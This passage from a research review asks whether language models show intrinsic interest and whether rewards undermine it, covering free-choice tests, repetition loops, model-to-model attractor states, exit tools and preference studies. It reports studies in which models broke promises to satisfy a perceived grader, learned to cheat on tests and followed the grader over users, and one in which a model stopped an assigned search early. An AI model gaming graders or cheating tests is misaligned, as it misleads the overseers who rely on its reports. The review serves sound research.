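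This seems to conflict with the payment experiment, where models tried harder for recipients they liked. The results may differ because sending money leads directly to the donation, whereas an essay helps the sponsor's cause only if it wins. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly distinguishes incentives that are only stated from those built into a task's payoffs, such as a penalty subtracted from the score in a bargaining game. In four of its six tasks, the incentive only restated in words an objective the model already had, and it had very little effect.

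If a promised reward does not make a model work harder, withdrawing it probably could not reduce the model's interest the way it seems to in people. Persistence could still fall, because the conversation would show someone solving puzzles for points until the points ran out, and in most writing of that kind the person then stops.

### Rewards used in training

Rewarding a model for solving puzzles during post-training makes it more likely to solve them, quite possibly even when nobody has asked it to. Training would have an undermining effect if the model instead chose puzzles less often in a free period than it did before training. Any training can shift a model's defaults, so the researcher would also need, for comparison, a second copy that had the same amount of training on something else.

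This could happen if the model learned to solve puzzles only when something seems to be grading it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that training can make a model more sensitive to what it believes a grader wants. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another on invented documents stating that it rewards honesty. Then they gave the copies coding tasks that a model could finish only by breaking a promise.

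| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues argue that without a grader, nothing keeps such a model behaving as its developers intended. In a free-choice period it might drop the puzzles, or it might treat the period as still graded and continue. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to expect its interest in puzzles to fall below its starting level.

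In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe a training method that offers a closer parallel. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capitals. Normally the model picks up both habits. But when they began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals, which the instruction had not mentioned.

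*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and measures how much of a response the instruction accounts for:

amount explained = log(chance of the response with the instruction) − log(chance without it)

Suppose the model would answer a question in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. The amount explained by the instruction is log(0.90) − log(0.01) ≈ 4.5, using natural logarithms. A rise from 1% to 100% would be about 4.6, so training can add only about 0.1 when the instruction is present.

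A common explanation of the undermining effect is similar, since a child who draws for a certificate has a reason for drawing other than liking it. But Tan and colleagues' model hardly ever answered in Spanish to begin with, so it only returned to its old behaviour, and no reward was involved. A test for undermining would have to start with something the model already does unprompted, such as writing the Game of Life. A researcher could train the model on more examples with a prompt that offers payment for each program, then remove the offer and check whether the model writes the program less often than it did originally.

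### A result the model may have read about

Even a clear drop in persistence might not mean that a model had lost interest. The human finding is well known, and Madrian's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* describes the experiment behind it for general readers. A model that learned from such accounts could recognise the situation and imitate a participant losing interest.

Molinaro and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results. Gemini's play in the fishing game was close to people's on every measure, but Gemini may have learned from Holton and colleagues' data, which were already public. Still, training on text about people is not always enough to make a model act like them. When the prompt told Gemini and GPT-5 to behave like university students in a psychology study, their choices in the potion game became hardly more like people's. But the undermining effect can be stated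 in a single sentence, so it would be much easier to imitate than someone's choices over dozens of trials.

Disguising the experiment would help a little. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the names of the potions and ingredients with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", most models behaved much as before. A model could still recognise that a reward had been given and then withdrawn, whatever the activity was called.

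A researcher could check this more directly using Højmark and colleagues' method. One copy of a model would be trained on documents stating that rewards reduce people's interest, and another on documents stating that rewards increase it. Both would then take the same free-choice test. If the first copy did fewer puzzles after a reward was withdrawn and the second did more, the model would be acting out what it had read about people. If both did fewer, that explanation would be less likely, provided the researcher had first confirmed that each copy had learned what its documents said.

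## Could the conversation or training explain the continuation?

A model could carry on with a puzzle without being interested in it or having read about Deci. The puzzles already in the conversation may make another one likely, or the session may give the model no way to stop. Post-training may also have taught it to keep offering help, or to do whatever a grader would reward.

### Text that makes more of the same likely

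Conversational continuation is easiest to measure when the text repeats exactly. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a language model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the next copy. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off.

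The model is probably copying a pattern. Once "I love oranges" is in the text, "oranges" becomes a good guess the next time "I love" appears. Each copy the model writes makes the next more likely, so it can get stuck in a loop. People almost never repeat themselves this way. In a large collection of Wikipedia articles, whole sentences repeated back to back only about 0.02% of the time.

The effect also appeared with strings of random words, so it does not depend on the content being appealing. But it was stronger for sentences that had a higher initial probability under the model, which complicates comparisons between activities. If a model is initially more likely to produce number puzzles than word puzzles, number puzzles may also reinforce themselves more. A reliable difference in net persistence between the two could then arise without any difference in interest.

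Newer models have the same tendency as the one Xu and colleagues studied, which was tiny by current standards, though picking tokens with some randomness makes exact loops rarer. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examined models that listen and speak at the same time. In one of them, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. The researchers also inserted the word "purple" into conversations that had not mentioned it. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

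*LoopGuard* (2026) also notes that loops are hard to escape once they start. A model may fall back on repetition when it is uncertain what to write. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence of this from factual questions, where smaller models do it more. A free-choice period could create the same kind of uncertainty, because nothing in the text settles what comes next. A model might then write another puzzle simply because it has been writing puzzles.

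A model that persists in a free-choice test, though, writes new puzzles rather than just copying the old ones. There is less evidence that whole activities carry over in this way. *LLM Task Interference* (2024) filled conversations with examples of one task and then gave the model a different one. The tasks included exam questions and questions about tweets. Some switches made performance worse than in a fresh conversation. The harmful switches varied from model to model, and larger models were affected too. A finished task can therefore affect a model's later behavior. But the researchers chose the next task, so the study doesn't show that a model would choose to go back to the old one.

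If conversational continuation explains a model's persistence, the model should persist more after twenty puzzles than after five, and about as much with dull activities as with appealing ones. A person absorbed in puzzles might also want more of them after twenty, so the effect of puzzle count is weak evidence by itself. The content of the new puzzles is a better clue, because interest is a poor explanation if each puzzle is the previous one with different numbers.

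### Ten hours with nothing to do

Kellogg's *Does AI Get Bored?* describes an informal experiment from September 2025. He told more than a dozen models that they had ten hours to use however they wanted. Time was measured by the amount of text a model wrote, so a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens had used three hours after writing 30,000. The only reply a model received was the time remaining.

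Most of the models fell into what Kellogg calls collapse, a long run of messages that hardly differ from one another. DeepSeek V3 kept asking what the countdown was for and offering to set a reminder. Moonshot's Kimi K2 drew one clock after another. DeepSeek R1 wrote pages about how to convert the remaining hours into minutes. Because the remaining time was the only subject anyone had given R1, how long it spent on these conversions does not by itself show a devotion to arithmetic.

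GPT-5 did much better, and some of its conversations never collapsed. In one, it planned a routine and carried it out, inventing a programming language, writing a story in five parts and doing memory exercises. This looks more like a person making good use of a free day, but keeping to a plan can also be a form of conversational continuation. A written plan stays in the text and makes its next item likely, as in Szeider's loop.

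Kellogg suspects that training models to work as agents helps them break out of repetition. R1 regularly broke out and V3 did not, although R1 is V3 with extra training in reasoning. This is only weak evidence because there were so few conversations per model.

In December 2025, Kellogg's AI assistant, Strix, described a follow-up experiment in *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*. GPT-4o-mini was invited to follow its curiosity and ran for 30 rounds. It kept proposing subjects without starting on any, and scored 47% on a measure of collapse. When the program also inserted a personality description, the score fell to 34%. But in a further test, two other descriptions produced scores of 47% to 49%, and the main difference between the results was which subject the model repeated itself on. This experiment was informal too, and the difference between 34% and 47% may not mean much.

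### Two copies that have to keep talking

Kellogg's models could not end their sessions. Two copies of a model also cannot end their conversation when a program passes each copy's message to the other as its next input. Post-training has taught both copies to answer messages, so they reply even to a goodbye.

In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described 200 such conversations of 30 turns, which began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of its open-ended conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss"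 attractor state, where an attractor is a condition that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

Thirty turns on one subject are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem, because the copies ended the conversation after about seven turns when Anthropic let them. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped before the emoji and the silences. So the copies chose the subject whether or not they could leave, but they continued past the first quarter of the conversation only when they couldn't.

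One proposed explanation for the drift is that each copy replies with slightly more enthusiasm than its partner showed. If every message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first (1.1^29 ≈ 16). A small bias in the model could therefore produce an extreme ending even if the model had no strong attachment to the subject.

In April 2026, in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the same kind of experiment for a range of models, with 200 conversations each. Three of them show how much the results changed:

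| Model | Most common subject | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Cosmic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The Mythos Preview conversations are the clearest case of continuation without any sign of wanting to continue. In one, a copy promised not to answer any more symbols. The other copy thanked it and said this would be the last word. The program then called the first copy again, and that copy sent a turtle emoji.

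Anthropic also found that some copies began by inventing a small task to do together but dropped it within a few turns. These copies kept talking for a long time but did not stay with any particular activity for long. The default subjects can also displace an assigned task. In Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 4, the model reached the "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations, even though it had a specific task or role.

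A conversation's direction also depends on the partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers so that replies with similar content had similar lists. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation drifted towards an ending typical of that model, whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, other models shifted towards Claude Haiku 4.5's habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano readily shifted towards its partner's.

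To show that each model has its own kind of ending, Ko and Geiping calculated a separation score:

separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings / average squared distance of the model's endings from their own centre

They treat a score above 1 as a sign that models' endings differ, and all eight models scored between 1.5 and 4.1. But the distance in the numerator includes the scatter of both sets of endings, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with identical endings would score about 2, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 4.1, was far above that. Their other checks provide better evidence, because similar endings returned when they repeated some conversations or gave both copies a neutral role. If models do have characteristic endings, a researcher who has a second model play the user in a free-choice test may also measure that model's habits.

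A human user's messages can also keep a model going. Anthropic repeatedly sent Mythos Preview the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model typically settled on a way to entertain itself, such as a serial story, and built on it for 50 to 100 turns. The model chose this long project itself, since nobody had asked for a story or promised anything in return. But every "hi" prompted a reply, and each chapter made another chapter likely. In an earlier one-off test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned the user that it would stop responding, but it still sent a reply that read "[No response]".

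### When models can leave

A model that can exit isn't forced to continue, but it may stay without any interest in what it is doing. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) gave three open models a way to leave real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Depending on the method, the model could leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering an inserted question about whether it wanted to leave. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

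The method probably caused many of these exits. The inserted question produced false exits, and its results changed with the order of the two answers. Models were also more likely to leave, sometimes much more, when a different model had written the earlier replies. Allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimated the true exit rate at 0.06% to 7%. The second problem may be partly due to GPT-4's stock refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", which often led other models to leave, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Earlier text in a conversation can therefore make a model leave as well as continue.

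Even at the top of the corrected range, models stay in more than nine out of ten conversations. They probably don't find all of those conversations interesting. Staying with a user seems to be their default, so a model's failure to use an available exit is only weak evidence of interest.

When models leave, they often seem to be avoiding something. Anthropic had Opus 4 talk to 850 simulated users and counted how often it left before turn seven. It left most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content or for help violating someone's privacy, and least often when they wanted help with code, legal questions or explanations. Since 2025, Opus 4 has also had an exit tool in Anthropic's own product, with instructions to use it only as a last resort. A model that has learned to treat leaving as a last resort might keep doing dull puzzles no matter how many it is given.

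The two copies of Opus 4 that left after seven turns do not fit this pattern, because their conversations were friendly throughout. They may have left because the conversation had reached a natural end and no user was waiting for an answer. A model might likewise use the exit more readily in a free-choice session without a user than in an ordinary chat.

### Offering more help

Post-training rewards a model for being useful, which gives it a reason to continue even when it could leave. By far the most common behaviour in Kellogg's experiment was attending to the user. Models that had just been told the time was their own offered to plan the user's day or searched for news the user might like. Some looked up what to do when bored and passed the ideas on to the user. Kozachek and Srivastava's models, left with a folder of records, often wrote that they needed an instruction.

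After a set of puzzles, the same habit could lead a model to ask whether the user would like another, to recheck its answers, or to write ten more puzzles in case they were useful. A researcher should count offers separately, because making an offer doesn't continue the activity. The extra puzzles would count as persistence, but the model would be writing them for the user. Its motivation would be extrinsic even if it in some sense cared about helping, as it is for Ryan and Deci's would-be doctor.

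The closest human parallel is ego-involved persistence, in which a student may keep working on puzzles out of worry about being bad at them. Like that worry, a model's habit of helping continues into the free-choice period after the task ends. The student might return to unsolved puzzles before trying new ones to prove they can solve them, and the model might do the same to complete the job.

The parallel between ego-involved people and helpful models doesn't extend to what would make them stop. Praise tended to stop ego-involved people, apparently by settling a doubt about their ability, but a helpful model need not have any such doubt. Praise might stop the model, because thanks often end a conversation, or lead it to do more puzzles, because a pleased user may want more. So researchers can't use the effect of praise to detect helpfulness as they did to detect ego-involvement.

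Researchers also lack an easy comparison group. An experimenter can make some students ego-involved and leave the others alone, but every copy of a released model has already been through post-training. A researcher with access to the model from before post-training could test that version, but it would continue the text of the session like any other document and might not act as a participant.

Ego-involved people kept going when they received no positive feedback, but a model can leave after it fails. Ensign and colleagues describe chats in which Qwen2.5 7B made a mistake, accepted the user's correction, and then left because it had lost confidence in its ability to answer accurately. If a model behaved this way in a free-choice test, difficult puzzles would reduce its persistence, and a researcher could mistake this for a lack of interest.

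If helpfulness explains a model's persistence, its text should often address the user, and it should continue more when a user seems to be present. It should also prefer activities that produce something useful. A model that writes more puzzles when told a teacher will use them, and stops when told nobody will, is probably not writing them for their own sake.

### Working for a grader

A model may also continue because it expects a person or a program to score the session. Helping the user and pleasing a grader usually require the same actions. To distinguish the two motives, Højmark and colleagues used the same method as in their experiment on broken promises, but with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of o3 learned from invented documents that the grader prefers single marks and users prefer double, and another learned the reverse. Neither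 style is better, so if each copy uses the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

They did this with four versions of o3 from successive points in its training. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and invented European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader in all of these conflicts. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to their documents. The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but less consistent on two other main sets of tasks.

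Training a model to cheat made its coding style depend more on the grader's preference. When Højmark and colleagues reversed the grader's preference for one coding style, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed how often it used that style by an average of 33 percentage points. A version that had learned to cheat on its tests changed by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15 after it learned to cheat.

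All of these tasks involved code, and the versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures can't be applied directly to a released model with free time. But puzzles could be especially likely to bring out this behaviour, because a program can check their answers. The same is true of many problems used in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a program scores the model's attempts. A free-choice test using drawing or storytelling would resemble those problems less.

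In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for the same thing inside a related version of the model, using a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. During training, these sentences referred to a grader more and more often on coding tasks where a model could score points by making its work look good. Most only mentioned that a grader existed. But when Anthropic weakened the internal pattern behind them, the model announced less often that it was following instructions, so the pattern had some effect on behaviour, mainly on how the model presented its work. References to a grader were rare when Anthropic staff used the model for real work, which is another reason to place the free period at the end of ordinary work.

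A model acting to please a grader would continue if it expects points for every solved puzzle, but stop if it expects points for finishing cleanly. Persistence that changes with the model's beliefs about scoring is therefore a sign of this behavior. Removing the grader is not enough to prevent it, because models can be wrong about whether a grader is there, as Højmark and colleagues note.

### Trained to stop

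Training can also make a model stop an activity it would otherwise continue. Developers generally want an assistant to answer and end its turn, and an agent to finish the job and report back. Ensign and colleagues mention exit tools that other researchers built either to keep models from reasoning for too long or to save computing time on agents that had failed. A model with this kind of training might leave as soon as the puzzles were done, whatever its interests.

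Training against loops could have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues reduced repetition by teaching their model to give a sentence a lower probability each time it recurred. If a developer's training discouraged repetition more broadly, a model might stop an activity merely because it had already done a lot of it.

Some models stop even when their instructions tell them to continue. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively and take its time. The model made one search, reported that there was nothing relevant, and stopped. Its translated internal activity referred to running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. In another session, when the model stopped after a long effort to speed up some code, the translations included "I'm tired", though the model never mentioned tiredness in its own text. The translation tool sometimes invents details, and these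 are only two sessions. But a model that stops an assigned search because of a mistaken belief about its budget could stop a free-choice activity for the same reason.

A strong habit of stopping also makes interest harder to detect. Suppose that interest in number puzzles triples a model's odds of continuing after the task, where the odds are the chance of continuing divided by the chance of stopping. The effect on the percentages depends on where the model starts:

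| Chance of continuing without interest | With interest | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 2% | 5.8% | 3.8 points |

In 50 sessions of each kind, the model in the second row would continue about once without interest and three times with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Højmark and colleagues compared odds instead of percentages because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to change. This puts the two rows on the same scale, but it doesn't make up for having only four sessions in which the model continued. A model's failure to persist is therefore better evidence against interest when the same model persists in other activities.

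## Does free behaviour match what models say and choose?

Psychologists could partly separate enjoyment from pressure in people by checking whether those who persisted longest also reported the most interest. A similar check might help separate interest from helpfulness or habit in a model. Copies of one model are nearly identical, so a researcher would compare activities instead of individuals. For example, the model would rate fifty activities, and the researcher would check whether it continued longest with the ones it rated highest.

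Nobody appears to have published this comparison. But researchers have compared models' ratings with their choices between tasks, and those choices with what the models write when they are free to write anything.

### Ratings and choices

In the largest of these studies, *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum and colleagues gave five models 1,305 tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Before each task, the model rated its motivation to do it from 1 to 100.

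Each model rated every task twice, and the two sets of ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88. Most models' ratings changed by about 5 points, but Llama's changed by about 16. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings, with coding tasks near the top and repetitive ones near the bottom.

Ratings can be repeatable without measuring motivation. The tasks included 169 physical ones that the models could not perform and 70 that they were supposed to refuse. When the models explained their lowest ratings, they typically used words such as "capable", "physical" and "illegal", as well as "tedious". Some low ratings therefore probably meant that the model couldn't or shouldn't do the task.

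In separate sessions, the models saw 1,500 random pairs of tasks, with an instruction to choose one and do it. They were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher. Nahum and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's choices, which has this form if the model has no bias towards either position:

chance of choosing the higher-rated task = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × difference in ratings))

The number *b* measures how strongly the ratings predict the choices. For two tasks rated 10 points apart, the curves give:

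| Model | *b* | Chance of choosing the higher-rated task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.127 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.111 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.042 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.034 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.020 | 55% |

Across all pairs, the models chose the higher-rated task only 57.6% of the time. That figure probably understates the link between ratings and choices, because it seems to count pairs with equal ratings as misses. GPT-4o mini chose the higher-rated task just 49% of the time, although a given difference in ratings affected its choices more than any other model's.

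The software stopped each model as soon as it chose a task, before it began, and no free period followed. The study therefore measured which task a model would start, but not whether it would continue once free to stop.

The models did the tasks in other sessions, and their ratings were only weakly related to the length of their answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, depending on how and when the model gave the rating, so ratings and length shared 3% to 9% of their variation. Length is a crude measure of effort, since a story needs more words than a sum regardless of effort. The correlations with overall quality, as scored by GPT-4o, were a little higher (0.33 to 0.41). But a model that gives a low rating to a task it can't do will also do it badly, which would produce a correlation without any difference in effort.

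One of the questions, which asked the model after a task how motivated it was to do a similar one, would suit a free-choice test well. Asking a person this before the free period could affect what they did in it, and if they were asked afterwards, what they had done could affect their answer. With a model, a researcher can avoid both problems by copying the conversation at the end of the task, asking the question in one copy and starting the free period in the other.

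### What money and futility change

Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by adding a sentence about one of the two tasks:

| Sentence added to one task | Average share choosing that task | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Success will earn $1,000 | 81% | 68–95% |
| A threat of punishment | 62% | 43–79% |
| The task is too hard and effort is pointless | 12.5% | 1–25% |

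Money had a much weaker effect on the work itself. When GPT-4o was offered $1,000, its average rating rose from 82 to 92, but its answers shrank from 512 tokens to 461 and their quality fell slightly. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that promising a preferred outcome did not improve a model's writing. Rewards may affect which activity a model picks more than how well the model performs it. That would make an undermining experiment more promising than the writing results alone suggest, because free-choice persistence measures what the model picks.

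The futility sentence is harder to interpret because "no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction. GPT-4o rated tasks slightly higher with the sentence than without it (86 compared with 82), yet chose the futile task only 25% of the time, so a researcher who had only the ratings would have predicted the wrong choice. Perhaps discouragement brings out determined language when there is only one task, but makes the alternative more attractive when there are two.

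### From free writing to forced choice

Wang and colleagues gave 20 newer models forced choices and had them carry out what they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms).

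Preferring the short version might only mean that a model avoids long answers. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often each model chose it over a range of answer lengths, then compared the two kinds of task:

tedium aversion = average chance of choosing the short version of tedious tasks − the same chance for creative tasks

Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reason before answering. Among the nine that did not reason first, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

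Models may avoid long lists of temperature conversions because they are boring or because they might make mistakes. A conversion can be wrong, and doubling the number of conversions doubles the chances of a mistake, whereas there is no single correct metaphor. A free-choice test could help distinguish these explanations. Making the conversions easier should increase persistence if models are avoiding mistakes, but should make little difference if they are avoiding repetition.

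The other experiment comes closer to linking free behaviour with choice. Wang and colleagues first let models write whatever they liked. For each piece, Llama 3.3 70B then wrote a question that the piece might have answered. An essay about fungi, for example, became a casual question about why scientists find fungi so special. The researchers mixed 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real ones from Quora, such as requests for product recommendations, relationship advice and troubleshooting. Each model then chose one question from each pair it was shown and answered it.

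Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine types of real question. The researchers expressed the preferences as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a difference in ratings gives the chance of winning:

chance of choosing the higher-rated question = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types was usually more than 600 points. At 600 points, the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

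This is the closest link yet between free behaviour and choice, because the leisure questions came from what models had written freely, and the choices took place in new sessions, where no earlier essay could influence them. But the models may default to reflective writing, which would lead them to write reflective essays when the subject is open and to choose the reflective question when given two. The two results would then agree because they measure the same tendency. Neither shows whether a model would stay with a reflective subject after a task had ended.

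Other differences between the two sets of questions could also explain the preference. Llama wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, although Llama had instructions to imitate the careless style of real users. The leisure questions also tended to be abstract, and the most popular real questions were those that asked for an explanation of a concept. All 20 models saw the same leisure questions, so the experiment can't show that a model prefers the subjects it chose itself. A researcher could test that by offering each model questions based on its own essays alongside questions based on another model's.

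The match may also be limited to writing. When the same models had free time with tools, some drew fractals or read astronomy news instead of writing reflective essays. Wang and colleagues did not offer those activities in a forced choice. They offered professional tasks, and models tended to prefer scientific and technical work to property and retail work, but those tasks were not based on what the models had done freely.

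### Choosing to do nothing

Forced choice is a limited check on persistence because a model that picks puzzles over tax forms might still prefer doing neither. Anthropic addressed this in its report on the Claude 4 models by including an option to decline. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, an informal study that used a similar method, explains that Anthropic set the rating of this option to zero. A positive rating therefore means that the model tends to choose the task over declining.

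The informal study's list of tasks included "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like", which is useful because a free-choice period offers much the same alternatives. But a positive rating shows only that a model would start an activity, not that it would persist, just as a person may happily start a crossword and soon put it down.

Anthropic has also reported task preferences for Claude Mythos and Opus 4.6. According to Wang and colleagues, its reports cover how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it gives the model. The reports are therefore useful for predicting which kinds of work a Claude model will accept, but less useful for predicting whether it will prefer one harmless puzzle to another.

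### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they liked with where they went in a simple virtual building. The researchers first asked three Claude models, 300 times each, what they would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity.

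The building had four rooms, each with 20 letters addressed to the model. One room's letters were about the model's favourite topics. The others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour with previews of the letters, the model could move between rooms, read letters or wait. In some sessions, it learned after four letters that entering a room now cost coins, with the favourite room ten times as expensive as the critical one. In others, entering a room earned coins, and the critical room paid ten times as much as the favourite. There were ten sessions of each kind per model. The share of letters that came from the favourite room was:

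| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

A model with no preference would read about 25% of its letters in each room. Compared with that baseline, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted as their stated interests suggested when there were no coins, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. Stated interests can evidently match behaviour in one model but predict little about it in another from the same company.

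The match in the two newer models might not be specific to their own interests, since both named much the same topics. Giving each model a room based on another model's favourites would test this. The sessions also had no exit, and the prompt described the model as an agent reading letters, so reading something was part of its role. Small changes in what the model knew could alter that role, as when Tagliabue and Dung told Sonnet 3.7 that there were 80 letters and it treated the number as an instruction to read them all.

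Coins changed the models' behaviour even though they bought nothing. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, mostly by walking in and out of the critical room. Sonnet 4 read more critical letters than favourite ones when entering the critical room earned more coins. Models earned coins for entering a room, not for reading in it, so these figures don't show how far a reward can change a model's interest in the letters.

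These sessions include the periods before and during payment from Deci's experiment, but not the period after it. A researcher could easily add one by making the favourite room pay best for a while, then stopping the coins and seeing whether Sonnet 4 went back to reading about 55% of its letters there or read fewer than before. A control group that never received coins would show how much of any drop came from having already read most of the interesting letters.

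### How far preferences carry over

A preference that a model states in one conversation may have little effect on what it does in another. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five unnamed models which of two organisations they preferred, for every possible pair of 72. They then tested whether the answers predicted four kinds of behaviour in separate sessions:

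| Behaviour | Link with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which organisation to give to | Very strong in all five models (0.94 to 0.98) |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less preferred organisations in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an organisation | Slightly better for preferred organisations in two models, worse in one, no clear link in two |
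| Longer tasks with tools, also for an organisation's benefit | No reliable link |

Even where preferences improved a model's answers, the effect was tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred organisations to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The tests with longer tasks were too small to detect an effect of that size.

The link was strongest where the behaviour most resembled the original question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so a correlation of 0.98 between the answers adds little information. Choosing to continue with puzzles is very different from rating them, and Slama and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that one will predict the other.

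They suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. The first, which they think likely, is that the preferences are learned associations that affect what a model says but not how it works. The second is that training to be helpful makes a model do its best for any user, whatever it prefers. If the second is right, preferences should have more influence when nobody needs help, and a free-choice period without a user is a good test of that.

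*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found another gap between answers and actions, this time in games.

The 2026 paper used each model's answers to estimate how much weight the model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. It then used these estimates to predict the model's behaviour in the last round of each game, when there were no later rounds to plan for. Predictions and behaviour differed most consistently over how much money the model itself received.

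### Preferences that change with the persona

A model's preferences also depend on the character it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks, and scored each task from those choices. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, its scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with its scores as an ordinary assistant. A comparison of a model's ratings or choices with its free behaviour therefore needs the model to play the same character in both. If a model rates puzzles while acting as an assistant and then has free time under a system prompt that casts it as an explorer, a mismatch may reflect only the change of character.

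Gilg and colleagues also looked for a third kind of evidence inside the models. They fitted a formula that predicts a task's score from the model's internal activity as it reads the task. On tasks not used in the fitting, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers strengthened the corresponding internal pattern for one task and weakened it for the other, Gemma's chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the change cut it to about 1%. The same intervention had no comparable effect on Qwen.

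In a free-choice session, a researcher could measure this pattern for each activity and check whether the model continued longest with the activities that scored highest. Unlike ratings, this measure does not require the model to describe itself. But it is not independent of choice, since the researchers built the formula from choices. It may also measure something broader than liking. In Gemma, the formula gave true statements higher scores than false ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the true statement would score higher in about 91% of random true-false pairs. A high score for a puzzle might therefore mean only that the model represents it as correct or appropriate, without being particularly interested in it.

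### Are reports and choices independent?

Tagliabue and Dung argue that when several independent measures agree across many conditions, they are probably measuring the same thing. One objection is that a model's reports and choices are not independent, because the same training shaped both. A model that had only learned to act like a thoughtful assistant who loves ideas and dislikes chores would still report those preferences, choose accordingly and write reflective essays when left alone, so all three measures would agree.

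Some of the models' ratings seem to imitate people's. Nahum and colleagues asked one group of people how motivated a typical person would be to do each of 60 of the tasks, and their answers correlated with the models' ratings at 0.47. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they cannot do.

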